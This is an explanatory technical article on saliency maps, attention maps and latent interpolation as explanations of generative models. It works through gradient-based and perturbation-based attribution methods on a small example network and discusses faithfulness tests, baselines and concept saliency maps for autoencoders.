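# Saliency maps, attention maps and latent interpolation as explanations of generative models

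## Generative models and the three kinds of picture used to explain them

A generative model is a computer program, now almost always a neural network, that produces new images, text or other data resembling the examples it learned from. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and the result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections. A person can learn almost nothing from reading them, so researchers who want to know why a model produced a certain output often draw a picture instead.

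Three kinds of picture are commonly used to explain generative models. A saliency map is a heat map that scores each part of an input by its influence on a chosen model output. An attention map shows how much weight a network gives to other parts of its input when it processes one part. A latent interpolation is a series of outputs that a model generates from points on a path between two vectors (lists of numbers).

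Saliency maps came out of work on image classifiers, networks that take a photograph and return a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "sheep" and "cow". Much of the research on these maps also studies classifiers, and not all of its findings apply to models that generate images.

### The models

The variational autoencoder is the easiest generator to start with because its parts have separate jobs. An encoder network compresses a training image into a short latent vector (strictly, into an average and a spread for each number in the vector), and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that vector. Training favours good reconstructions and pushes the latent vectors towards a standard bell-curve distribution centred on zero. After training, the encoder is no longer needed to generate images, and the decoder can turn a random vector drawn from the bell curve into a new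 image. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, write generation as x = f(z), where z is the latent vector, f the generator and x the image. The latent space is the space of all such vectors.

A generative adversarial network has the same form, x = f(z), but is trained differently. A generator turns random latent vectors into images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator's weights to make the discriminator err more often. The standard version has no encoder, so getting a latent vector for a real photograph requires searching for one that reproduces it.

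Text-to-image diffusion models start from noise. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, Stable Diffusion, as having three components. A language network converts the words of the prompt into vectors. A variational autoencoder provides a compressed representation of the picture, called a latent space, where most of the computation takes place. A denoiser, trained on captioned images with added noise, estimates how to remove that noise. To make a new picture, the program fills the latent vector with random numbers, then repeatedly runs the denoiser and subtracts some of the estimated noise. Tang and colleagues used 30 of these steps per image. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent vector into pixels. The prompt influences every step through cross-attention layers, a design that goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*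 (2021).

Most language models write one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Diffusion language models instead learn to fill in masked tokens in a text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train both kinds in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

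### Gradients and attention

A gradient measures how sensitive a number computed by the network, such as the probability of "cow", is to each pixel. Brightening one pixel slightly changes the probability, and the ratio of that change to the change in brightness approaches a fixed value as the change in brightness shrinks towards zero. That value is the derivative for the pixel, and the gradient is the list of derivatives for all the pixels. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, so gradients take little compute. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of large ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the gradient is about 0.034, so x seems hardly to matter, yet setting x to 0 lowers the function from 0.993 to 0. As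 Madsen and colleagues point out, someone who asks whether a feature mattered usually wants to know what would happen if it were removed, or at least changed a lot. The gradient approximates that effect well only where the network is almost linear.

Attention is the operation by which a network mixes information between positions, where a position may be a token in a text or a small patch of an image. It is the central part of the transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Their formula is

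Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network holds a vector for each position and multiplies it by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the network computes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it can attend to. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key, stops the products from growing with d. The softmax then exponentiates the results and rescales them so that they are positive and sum to 1. The resulting numbers are the attention weights, and the output is the average of the value vectors using those weights. Q, K and V in the formula are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices.

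For example, suppose d is 4 and a query has dot products of 4 and 0 with two keys. Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output consists mostly of the first value vector. These attention weights differ from the network's trained weights in that the network computes them afresh for each input.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. A language model uses self-attention with a mask that stops each token from drawing on later ones. In cross-attention, the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another. In a text-to-image diffusion model, for example, positions in the unfinished image supply the queries, and the words of the prompt supply the keys and values.

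Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention operations, called heads, side by side in each of six encoder layers. This produces 48 tables of attention weights for a single input sentence in the encoder alone. Drawing a single attention map therefore requires choosing one such table or averaging several.

### Three pictures

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give a standard image classifier a photograph of several sheep, and its predictions include "cow". Their method blanks out random parts of the photograph thousands of times, records the probability of "cow" each time, and gives high scores to pixels that tended to be visible when the probability was high. The resulting heat map is reddest over the one black sheep. People take a heat map like this to show which parts of the input were responsible for the output, and here it seems useful. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black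 sheep may have been scarce in the training data. That is a reasonable guess, but the heat map contains no information about the training data, so checking it would require counting the black sheep in that data.

Attention maps are meant to show which part of an image a word influenced. Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "monkey with hat walking", collected the cross-attention weights for each word, and overlaid them on the finished picture as a heat map. The map for "hat" marks where image positions drew on that word. A bright patch records mixing proportions, which don't establish that the word made those pixels.

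Latent interpolation can be illustrated with a generator trained on portraits. Suppose one latent vector, z₀, decodes to a young woman with long hair and another, z₁, decodes to an old man with a beard. Decoding (1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁ for t = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 typically produces a row of eleven faces in which the hair shortens, the skin ages and a beard gradually appears. Viewers tend to take such a row as an answer to the much broader question of what the model has learned. They may conclude, for example, that it arranges faces in an orderly way and hasn't merely stored its training photographs. The straight line between the two vectors is a convention, and Arvanitidis and colleagues argue that a curved path is often more natural.

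### Faithfulness and plausibility

All three kinds of picture can convince a viewer without accurately representing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, which researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output.

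Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between useful and faithful explanations with an invented system that draws heat maps over text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with these maps than without them, because they learn that highlighted punctuation means a wrong answer, but none of the maps shows what the model relied on. So a study showing that an explanation improves people's decisions doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model wouldn't need the explanation.

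The same objection applies to a popular shortcut, checking whether the highest-valued point of a saliency map falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues mention a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A faithful map would highlight the road and score lower as a result.

They proposed two tests that need no human annotation. Both rank the pixels by their attributions, the scores that the saliency method gave them, and track the target score, the number that the attributions are supposed to explain. The deletion test starts from the intact image and sets pixels to zero in batches, highest-scoring first, recording the target score after each batch until the image is blank. If the map picked out pixels that mattered, the target score falls fast and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and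 restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. On one standard classifier, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, a widely used method based on gradients.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied both tests to a classifier of breast MRI scans. In the malignant case they show, every class-specific saliency method marked the lesion. A radiologist judging by eye would have little reason to reject any of the maps, and might like Grad-CAM's least because it was the most diffuse. But Grad-CAM tied for best in the deletion test, with an area of 0.336. Two of the methods with tidier-looking maps scored 0.412 and 0.417, and removing patches in random order scored 0.512.

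But those figures depend on how one removes a patch. When Poolpol and colleagues painted patches black, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random order scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished good maps from random ones. This is probably because a scan with black squares resembles nothing in the training data, so the classifier responds to the squares as much as to the missing tissue. The better figures came from blocking the patches inside the network's attention computation. Petsiuk and colleagues found the same problem in 2018. Restoring an oval region onto a plain background can make a classifier label the image a balloon, so their insertion test begins with a blurred image.

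A high insertion score shows that the restored pixels are enough to bring the target score back, but *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the network may have reached that score through a different internal process than it used for the whole image. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, which seems the sensible way to read these scores.

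### Observing and intervening

Deletion and insertion are interventions, in which a researcher changes an input or an internal part of the model and looks at what happens to the output. Reading an attention weight is an observation, because the researcher only records a number that the network computes during its normal run.

The difference matters because a network can contain information that it never uses. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in a network's internal activity. Madsen and colleagues note that a probe can detect the concept perfectly even when the network doesn't use it to make its prediction. To find out whether the network uses the concept, researchers would have to change the relevant activity and run the network again.

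Gradients fall between observation and intervention. Computing a gradient changes nothing, but it predicts the effect of very small changes, and the prediction may fail for large ones. Latent interpolation is literally an intervention, since somebody changes the latent vector and generates again. But every number in the vector changes at once, so we can't use the row of faces to attribute the beard to any one number.

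Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of interventions. The attributions must predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for inputs altered in that way (validity). The black squares on the MRI scans do not meet the validity requirement.

### One score or many

For a classifier, the target score is the probability that the network computes for a class such as "cow", and a researcher can ask which pixels raised it. A generator has no single obvious score, because a reply of 500 tokens comes from 500 successive predictions, each of which depends on the tokens before it. To explain the word "horse" in an image caption, Petsiuk and colleagues used the probability of that word given the photograph and the preceding words. *Saliency-R1* (2026) instead uses the average log-probability that a model assigns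 to its own whole reply. Both choices are defensible, and they can lead to different maps of the same photograph.

The problem is worse for images, since a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 of them. Tang and colleagues rejected gradients for Stable Diffusion because the method would need a backward pass for every pixel at every time step, or nearly eight million passes for a picture of that size and 30 steps. Intervening on the prompt was also difficult, because in their pilot experiments even minor changes to the input produced significantly different images. Deleting "hat" from the prompt, for example, may also change the monkey's pose and the background. A pixel that was part of the brim may then be part of a tree, so its change in colour cannot be attributed to the loss of the hat alone.

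## How saliency maps are computed

The classic saliency methods appeared between 2013 and 2017, usually as a repair for some fault in an earlier one. A network small enough to work through by hand shows many of these faults:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. It is what makes many networks nonlinear, and several saliency methods differ only in how they treat it.

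The network computes z = 1 − x₁ − x₂, then h = ReLU(z), then f = 1 − h. With both inputs at 0, z and h are 1 and the output is 0. At (0.2, 0.2), z and h are 0.6 and the output is 0.4. At (1.0, 0.6), z is −0.6, so h is 0 and the output is 1. The output rises with the sum of the inputs until that sum reaches 1, then stays flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use a one-input version of this function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to show what goes wrong with gradients.

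### Gradients

The simplest saliency map is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values. There, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates its class score S, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of S. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value:

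M = max over colour channels of |∂S/∂x|

Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues also built an object locator on top of these maps and entered it in a 2013 competition. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Nobody had trained the network on object positions, so this result shows that the maps carry some information about where objects are.

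In the small network, backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of the three steps. The derivative of f with respect to h is −1, and so is the derivative of z with respect to either input. The ReLU's derivative is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. At (0.2, 0.2), the gradient is (−1)(1)(−1) = 1 for each input. At (1.0, 0.6), it is (−1)(0)(−1) = 0 for each, so the map is blank even though moving from (0, 0) to (1.0, 0.6) raises the output from 0 to 1, a problem researchers call saturation.

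Sundararajan and colleagues formalized the complaint as a requirement they call sensitivity, which plain gradients don't meet. If an input differs from the baseline (the reference input) in only one feature, and the output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.

A popular variant multiplies each derivative by the input value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. It was originally meant to make maps sharper, but Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give a better reason to use it, which is that the products show how much each input contributes to the output. In their example, a linear model predicts the total value of two investments after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient, (1.05, 10), is useful for deciding where to invest the next pound. But if x₁ is 100,000 and x₂ is 1,000, the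 products are 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final sum comes from the investment with the smaller gradient.

At (0.2, 0.2), gradient times input gives (0.2, 0.2), which adds up to the output of 0.4. At (1.0, 0.6), it still gives (0, 0). *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) says that the product can address saturation, but it can't where the gradient is exactly zero, as it is here.

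### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by using the gradient at many points instead of one. The user chooses a baseline x′, often a black image. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that the feature has moved:

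IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The points on the line from (0, 0) to (1.0, 0.6) are (α, 0.6α), with α running from 0 to 1. The two inputs add up to 1.6α, which reaches 1 at α = 0.625. The gradient is (1, 1) before that point and (0, 0) after it, so its average along the line is 0.625 for each input. Multiplying this average by the distance each input moves, 1.0 and 0.6, gives attributions of (0.625, 0.375).

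These sum to 1, exactly the change in the output. This property is completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the small changes in the output along a path gives the total change. As *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out, completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. Percentages computed from plain gradients would not have this interpretation.

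In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Ten points in the small example give (0.6, 0.36), which sums to 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the right total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking the sum and adding points if it is too far from the right total. A map therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a plain gradient.

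Completeness fixes only the total credit, so different paths can divide it differently. If the path raises x₁ to 1.0 before it raises x₂, x₁ gets all the credit and the result is (1, 0). If it raises x₂ first, the result is (0.4, 0.6), which also sums to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because no other single path always gives equal credit to two inputs that have equal values and play the same part in the function. Their preference is one of several reasonable ones, and Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

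### Choosing a baseline

The baseline represents the absence of a signal, and changing it can change the whole map. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. A black baseline gives attributions of (0.625, 0.375), as before. With a white baseline, (1, 1), the output starts at 1 and stays there along the path to (1.0, 0.6), so the attributions are (0, 0). Both maps are correct. The first divides the increase in output over a black image between the two pixels, and the second shows that the output is the same as for a white image.

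A pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem in *SmoothGrad* for maps that multiply by the input. A classifier may recognise a black ball on a white background, but if black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight the ball. A white baseline would allow the map to highlight the ball and would give the white background zero attribution.

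Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a target score near zero and contains no recognisable signal. The second condition is needed because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero, and a map that used this image as its baseline could contain traces of the microscope. An image of random noise would meet both conditions as well as a black image does, but they favour black partly for appearance, since it may give cleaner edges. For text, they replace each word's vector with zeros, although no real text produces such an input.

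Later researchers have tried other baselines. One is the average image of a dataset, which is a uniform grey for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Expected Gradients averages the result over many baselines drawn from the training data, and Blur Integrated Gradients replaces the straight line with a series of less and less blurred copies of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey want authors to report the baseline along with the map.

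### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over places that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the scatter might be a true picture of how the network works, but they suspected meaningless fluctuations. To look into it, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a slightly altered copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy was to add random noise to the image n times and average the n gradients:

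SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x + noise

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" found that a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image changed the maps little. Computing a map therefore takes about 50 backward passes.

In the small network at (1.0, 0.6), noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each input pushes the sum of the inputs below 1 in about 1.7% of copies. The gradient is (1, 1) in those copies and (0, 0) in the rest, so SmoothGrad gives about (0.017, 0.017). With a standard deviation of 0.5, it gives about (0.2, 0.2). The result therefore depends heavily on the noise level. Smilkov and colleagues chose the level by looking at the maps because they had no numerical measure of map quality.

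Sarpong and Commey show that the averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network's function. This no longer holds if the program takes the gradients' absolute values before averaging them.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had excited a given unit inside a network. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, runs the layers in reverse, from the unit back to the pixels. At each layer it does three things:

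- It undoes max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, by putting each value back where the largest one came from.
- It applies a ReLU to the result.
- It applies the network's own filters, flipped.

Simonyan and colleagues then showed that this is the same calculation as backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced a year later, also differs only there. Let R be the signal that arrives at a ReLU on the way back, and z the number that entered the same ReLU on the way forward. The backward rules are:

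- Backpropagation passes R on if z > 0.
- The deconvnet passes R on if R > 0.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on only if z > 0 and R > 0.

In every other case the ReLU passes back 0.

Springenberg and colleagues built a network without pooling layers. The deconvnet failed to produce sharp, recognisable images for the network's higher layers, but guided backpropagation succeeded. Springenberg and colleagues dropped negative signals because these come from units that lower the activation being studied, and they acknowledged that the result is no longer a true gradient.

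In the small network at (0.2, 0.2), the signal arriving at the ReLU is −1, the derivative of f with respect to h. Ordinary backpropagation passes it on because z is 0.6, and the next step multiplies it by −1 to give the correct gradient of (1, 1). Guided backpropagation replaces the −1 with 0, so the map is (0, 0), although raising either input raises the output by the same amount. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, criticise both modified rules for being unable to identify negative influences. The rules can miss positive influences too, as in this example, because two negative steps in a row make a positive effect. Sharpness is also a poor guide to how well a map explains the trained network, since Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones.

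### Grad-CAM

When a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" should differ. Smilkov and colleagues compared several methods by eye on such photographs, and guided backpropagation seemed the worst at separating the two. Grad-CAM gives up fine detail to get this separation. It uses the last convolutional layer of a network, whose output is a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps. Each feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey, slightly simplified:

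L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all positions

The program computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every position of every feature map, then averages it over positions to get one weight per feature map. It adds up the weighted feature maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. This takes one backward pass, which stops at the last convolutional layer.

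The small network has no spatial layout, but h can serve as a feature map with a single position. Its weight is −1, so at (0.2, 0.2) the total is −0.6, which the final ReLU turns into 0. Averaging the gradients can also erase information. If the gradient is +1 at one position of a feature map and −1 at another, the weight is 0 and the feature map contributes nothing to the total. The variant HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each activation by the gradient at the same position, without averaging.

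*Grad-CAM* (2016) recovers pixel detail by enlarging the coarse Grad-CAM map and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. The result is called Guided Grad-CAM. All of its fine lines come from guided backpropagation and share that method's faults. The Grad-CAM map only dims the lines outside its bright regions.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time. Under the common ε-rule, each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

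Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ ± ε)] Rⱼ

Here w is a weight, b is the constant the unit adds to its inputs, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that if ReLUs are the network's only nonlinear steps, the ε-rule gives the same result as gradient times input. So at (1.0, 0.6) the ε-rule gives (0, 0), and the constant 1 in f = 1 − h absorbs the whole score.

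DeepLIFT, a related method, fixes this by comparing each unit with its value at the baseline. It replaces the ReLU's derivative with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. From (0, 0) to (1.0, 0.6), h falls by 1 while z falls by 1.6, a ratio of 0.625. DeepLIFT gives attributions of (0.625, 0.375), the same as Integrated Gradients, in a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that it approximates Integrated Gradients well in most of their tests, but not on recurrent networks that multiply signals together.

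Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function. One of their examples is the pair

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's standard rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the upper network and (2, −1) for the lower one. This contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who list the rule as independent of how a network is built. Gradient times input is the same for both networks, so whether LRP also gives them different attributions depends on how its rule treats the constants.

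### Occlusion and SHAP

Other methods change the input and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". The attribution is simply the drop in the target score:

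f(x) − f(x with the part replaced)

In the small network at (1.0, 0.6), setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, and setting x₂ to 0 leaves it at 1, so occlusion gives (0.4, 0). Setting both to 0 lowers the output by the full 1. Occlusion gives x₂ no credit because x₁ alone is enough to keep the output at 1, and the same can happen with image patches that carry overlapping evidence. Ancona and colleagues show that the size of the grey patch changes the map, and that only larger patches highlight the main subject. Each patch needs its own forward pass, and elaborate versions can take hours for one image.

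SHAP handles overlap by removing features in many combinations. It builds on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The rule adds features one at a time, in every possible order, and a feature's attribution is the average change in the output when it is added. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 to the output and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it adds 0.6 and x₁ adds 0.4. The averages are (0.7, 0.3), which sum to 1, so SHAP is complete too.

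The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about 20 features. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Like Integrated Gradients, it needs a substitute for each absent feature, and the resulting mixtures may not resemble anything in the training data.

| Method | At (0.2, 0.2), output 0.4 | At (1.0, 0.6), output 1 | Typical cost |
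|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 backward pass |
| Gradient times input | (0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0) | 1 backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.625, 0.375) | 20–300 backward passes |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.2 | (0.98, 0.98) | (0.02, 0.02) | about 50 backward passes |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 backward pass |
| LRP, ε-rule | (0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0) | 1 backward pass |
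| DeepLIFT | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.625, 0.375) | 1 backward pass |
| Occlusion | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0) | 1 forward pass per patch |
| Exact Shapley value | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.3) | 2ᵈ forward passes for d features |

All the entries that need a baseline use (0, 0). Six of the nine methods give the same result at (0.2, 0.2) because the function is linear between that point and the baseline. Their results differ once the path crosses the bend, and a deep network has many bends.

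### From numbers to a picture

Most saliency methods produce a grid of positive and negative numbers, which must then be converted to colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that the choice of conversion can strongly affect the impression a map makes.

Taking the absolute values of gradients is common, and some researchers thought it gave clearer pictures for photographs. A white ball on a dark background tends to have positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, so the sign may reflect the lighting more than the evidence. The sign is informative for the handwritten digits in the standard test set, which are always white on black. It was also informative for a network that grades eye disease. Sundararajan and colleagues coloured positive attributions green and negative ones red on a retinal scan, and found that the lesions had positive edges and negative interiors,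 a difference that absolute values would have hidden.

A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so if the brightest colour stands for the largest value, the map may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore clip values at the 99th percentile. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives about 500 pixels the same maximum brightness, however much their gradients differ.

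Programs also tend to rescale each map to a fixed range. Adebayo and colleagues use −1 to 1, and acknowledge that this hides the sum of the attributions from Integrated Gradients, which equals the change in the target score. If the largest value is scaled to 1, attributions of (0.625, 0.375) and (0.00625, 0.00375) both become (1, 0.6). The map for a score that rose by only 0.01 can therefore look as vivid as the map for a score that rose from 0 to 1.

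Coarse maps look smooth because they are enlarged to the size of the image. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus trained, the feature maps that feed the final layers have 6 by 6 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A Grad-CAM map at that resolution would consist of 36 numbers, and enlarging it would produce its rounded outlines.

Overlaying a saliency map on the photograph makes the map easier to read but adds detail from the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues displayed some of their maps by scaling the brightness of the original pixels, so any texture in the bright areas belongs to the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues warn that multiplying gradients by the input can similarly copy a black-and-white edge from the image into the map, even where the gradient has no edge. Placing the map beside the photograph, with a colour scale that shows the values, avoids most of these problems.

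### Methods in current use

Most of these methods are still in use. Sarpong and Commey, who searched the literature through the end of 2024, describe Integrated Gradients as the most widely used method that follows a path from a baseline. They call KernelSHAP the default for arbitrary models and list a version of relevance propagation among the standard methods for transformers. Poolpol and colleagues included Grad-CAM in their 2026 tests on breast scans.

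The best scores on insertion and deletion tests now come from a kind of occlusion that needs more computation. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang et al., 2026) builds on a greedy search that divides an image into 64 regions. The search starts with the image fully masked, reveals the region that improves the score most, keeps it visible, and repeats this with the remaining regions. This takes about 4,100 forward passes per image. The paper also tests plain gradients, RISE and a version of Integrated Gradients as comparison methods.

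Gu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small language model that accepts images, on a benchmark for hallucinated answers about pictures. Greedy search had an insertion area of 0.93 and a deletion area of 0.37, while a method in the Grad-CAM family had 0.77 on both (lower is better for deletion). Gu and colleagues' refinement of the search raised the insertion area only from 0.931 to 0.935. Some of the search methods' lead comes from choosing regions by masking the image and measuring the target score, which is much the same way the insertion and deletion areas are measured. A more independent test would alter the image in a way the search had not used.

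## Saliency maps for models that generate rather than classify

A generator has no class score to explain, so a researcher who wants a saliency map has to choose or build another score. Gradient methods work with any number that the network computes from its inputs through steps with usable derivatives.

### Latent coordinates

In a variational autoencoder, any entry of the latent vector z that the encoder computes can replace the class score. In *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) put one entry into the Grad-CAM formula this way and used the feature maps of the encoder's last convolutional layer. This produces one map per entry, and they average the maps when they want a single picture.

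Grad-CAM's final ReLU suits class scores better than latent coordinates. It keeps the regions that raise the target score, which makes sense for the probability of "cow". But the sign of a latent coordinate is arbitrary. If a second autoencoder stores −z₃ where the first stores z₃, and its decoder flips the sign back, the two models generate the same images. Yet the ReLU removes the regions from one model's map that it keeps in the other's.

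Liu and colleagues mainly used their maps to find anomalies. They trained an autoencoder on one kind of image, such as the handwritten digit 1, and then gave it other digits. The target score was the sum of the entries in the encoder's average latent vector. For a 7, the map highlighted the horizontal bar, which a 1 doesn't have. They also tested the maps on videos of a walkway, where the anomalies were cars, bicycles and wheelchairs. The best maps separated anomalous pixels from normal ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Subtracting the autoencoder's reconstruction from the image gave 0.86. Results were more uneven on photographs of damaged objects, with an area of 0.98 for hazelnuts but 0.74 for capsules, where an ordinary autoencoder had reached 0.94.

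These figures are useful for showing how well the maps find defects that people had marked, but they don't test faithfulness. The sum is also an odd measure of abnormality. Training pulls the latent vectors of normal images towards zero, so a vector with large entries is unusual. But entries of 3 and −3 add up to 0, the same as for a perfectly average image. Summing the squares would avoid this.

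### Concept vectors

Most latent coordinates don't correspond to anything that a person could name. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, instead build a target score for a concept of the user's choice, such as smiling. They encode many images with the attribute and many without it, average the latent vectors in each group, and subtract:

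z_c = (average z with the attribute) − (average z without it)

The result is a concept vector. The concept score of an image is the dot product of this vector with the image's own latent vector, and the saliency map is the gradient of that score:

S = z_c · z, and M = ∂S/∂p for each pixel p

Suppose the latent space has two coordinates, smiling faces average (1.2, 0.3) and other faces average (0.2, 0.5). The concept vector is the difference, (1.0, −0.2). An image at (0.9, 0.1) has a concept score of 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88. With plain gradients, the concept map for this image is the gradient map for the first coordinate minus 0.2 times the gradient map for the second, so a concept map is a weighted sum of coordinate maps.

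Brocki and Chung trained an autoencoder with 400 latent coordinates on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and used 2,000 images per attribute for the averages. Adding the smile vector to a face's latent vector and decoding the result gave the face a smile and left most other features unchanged. Some attributes, such as heavy make-up and lipstick, are harder to separate because they tend to occur in the same photographs. Their concept vectors overlap, so a map for one partly explains the other.

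To compute their saliency maps, Brocki and Chung replaced the plain gradient with two modified versions. One was guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change when random weights replace the trained ones. The other, Rectified Gradient, passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the product of the signal and the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. For the same smile, guided backpropagation highlighted the mouth and chin, while Rectified Gradient highlighted the teeth and cheeks.

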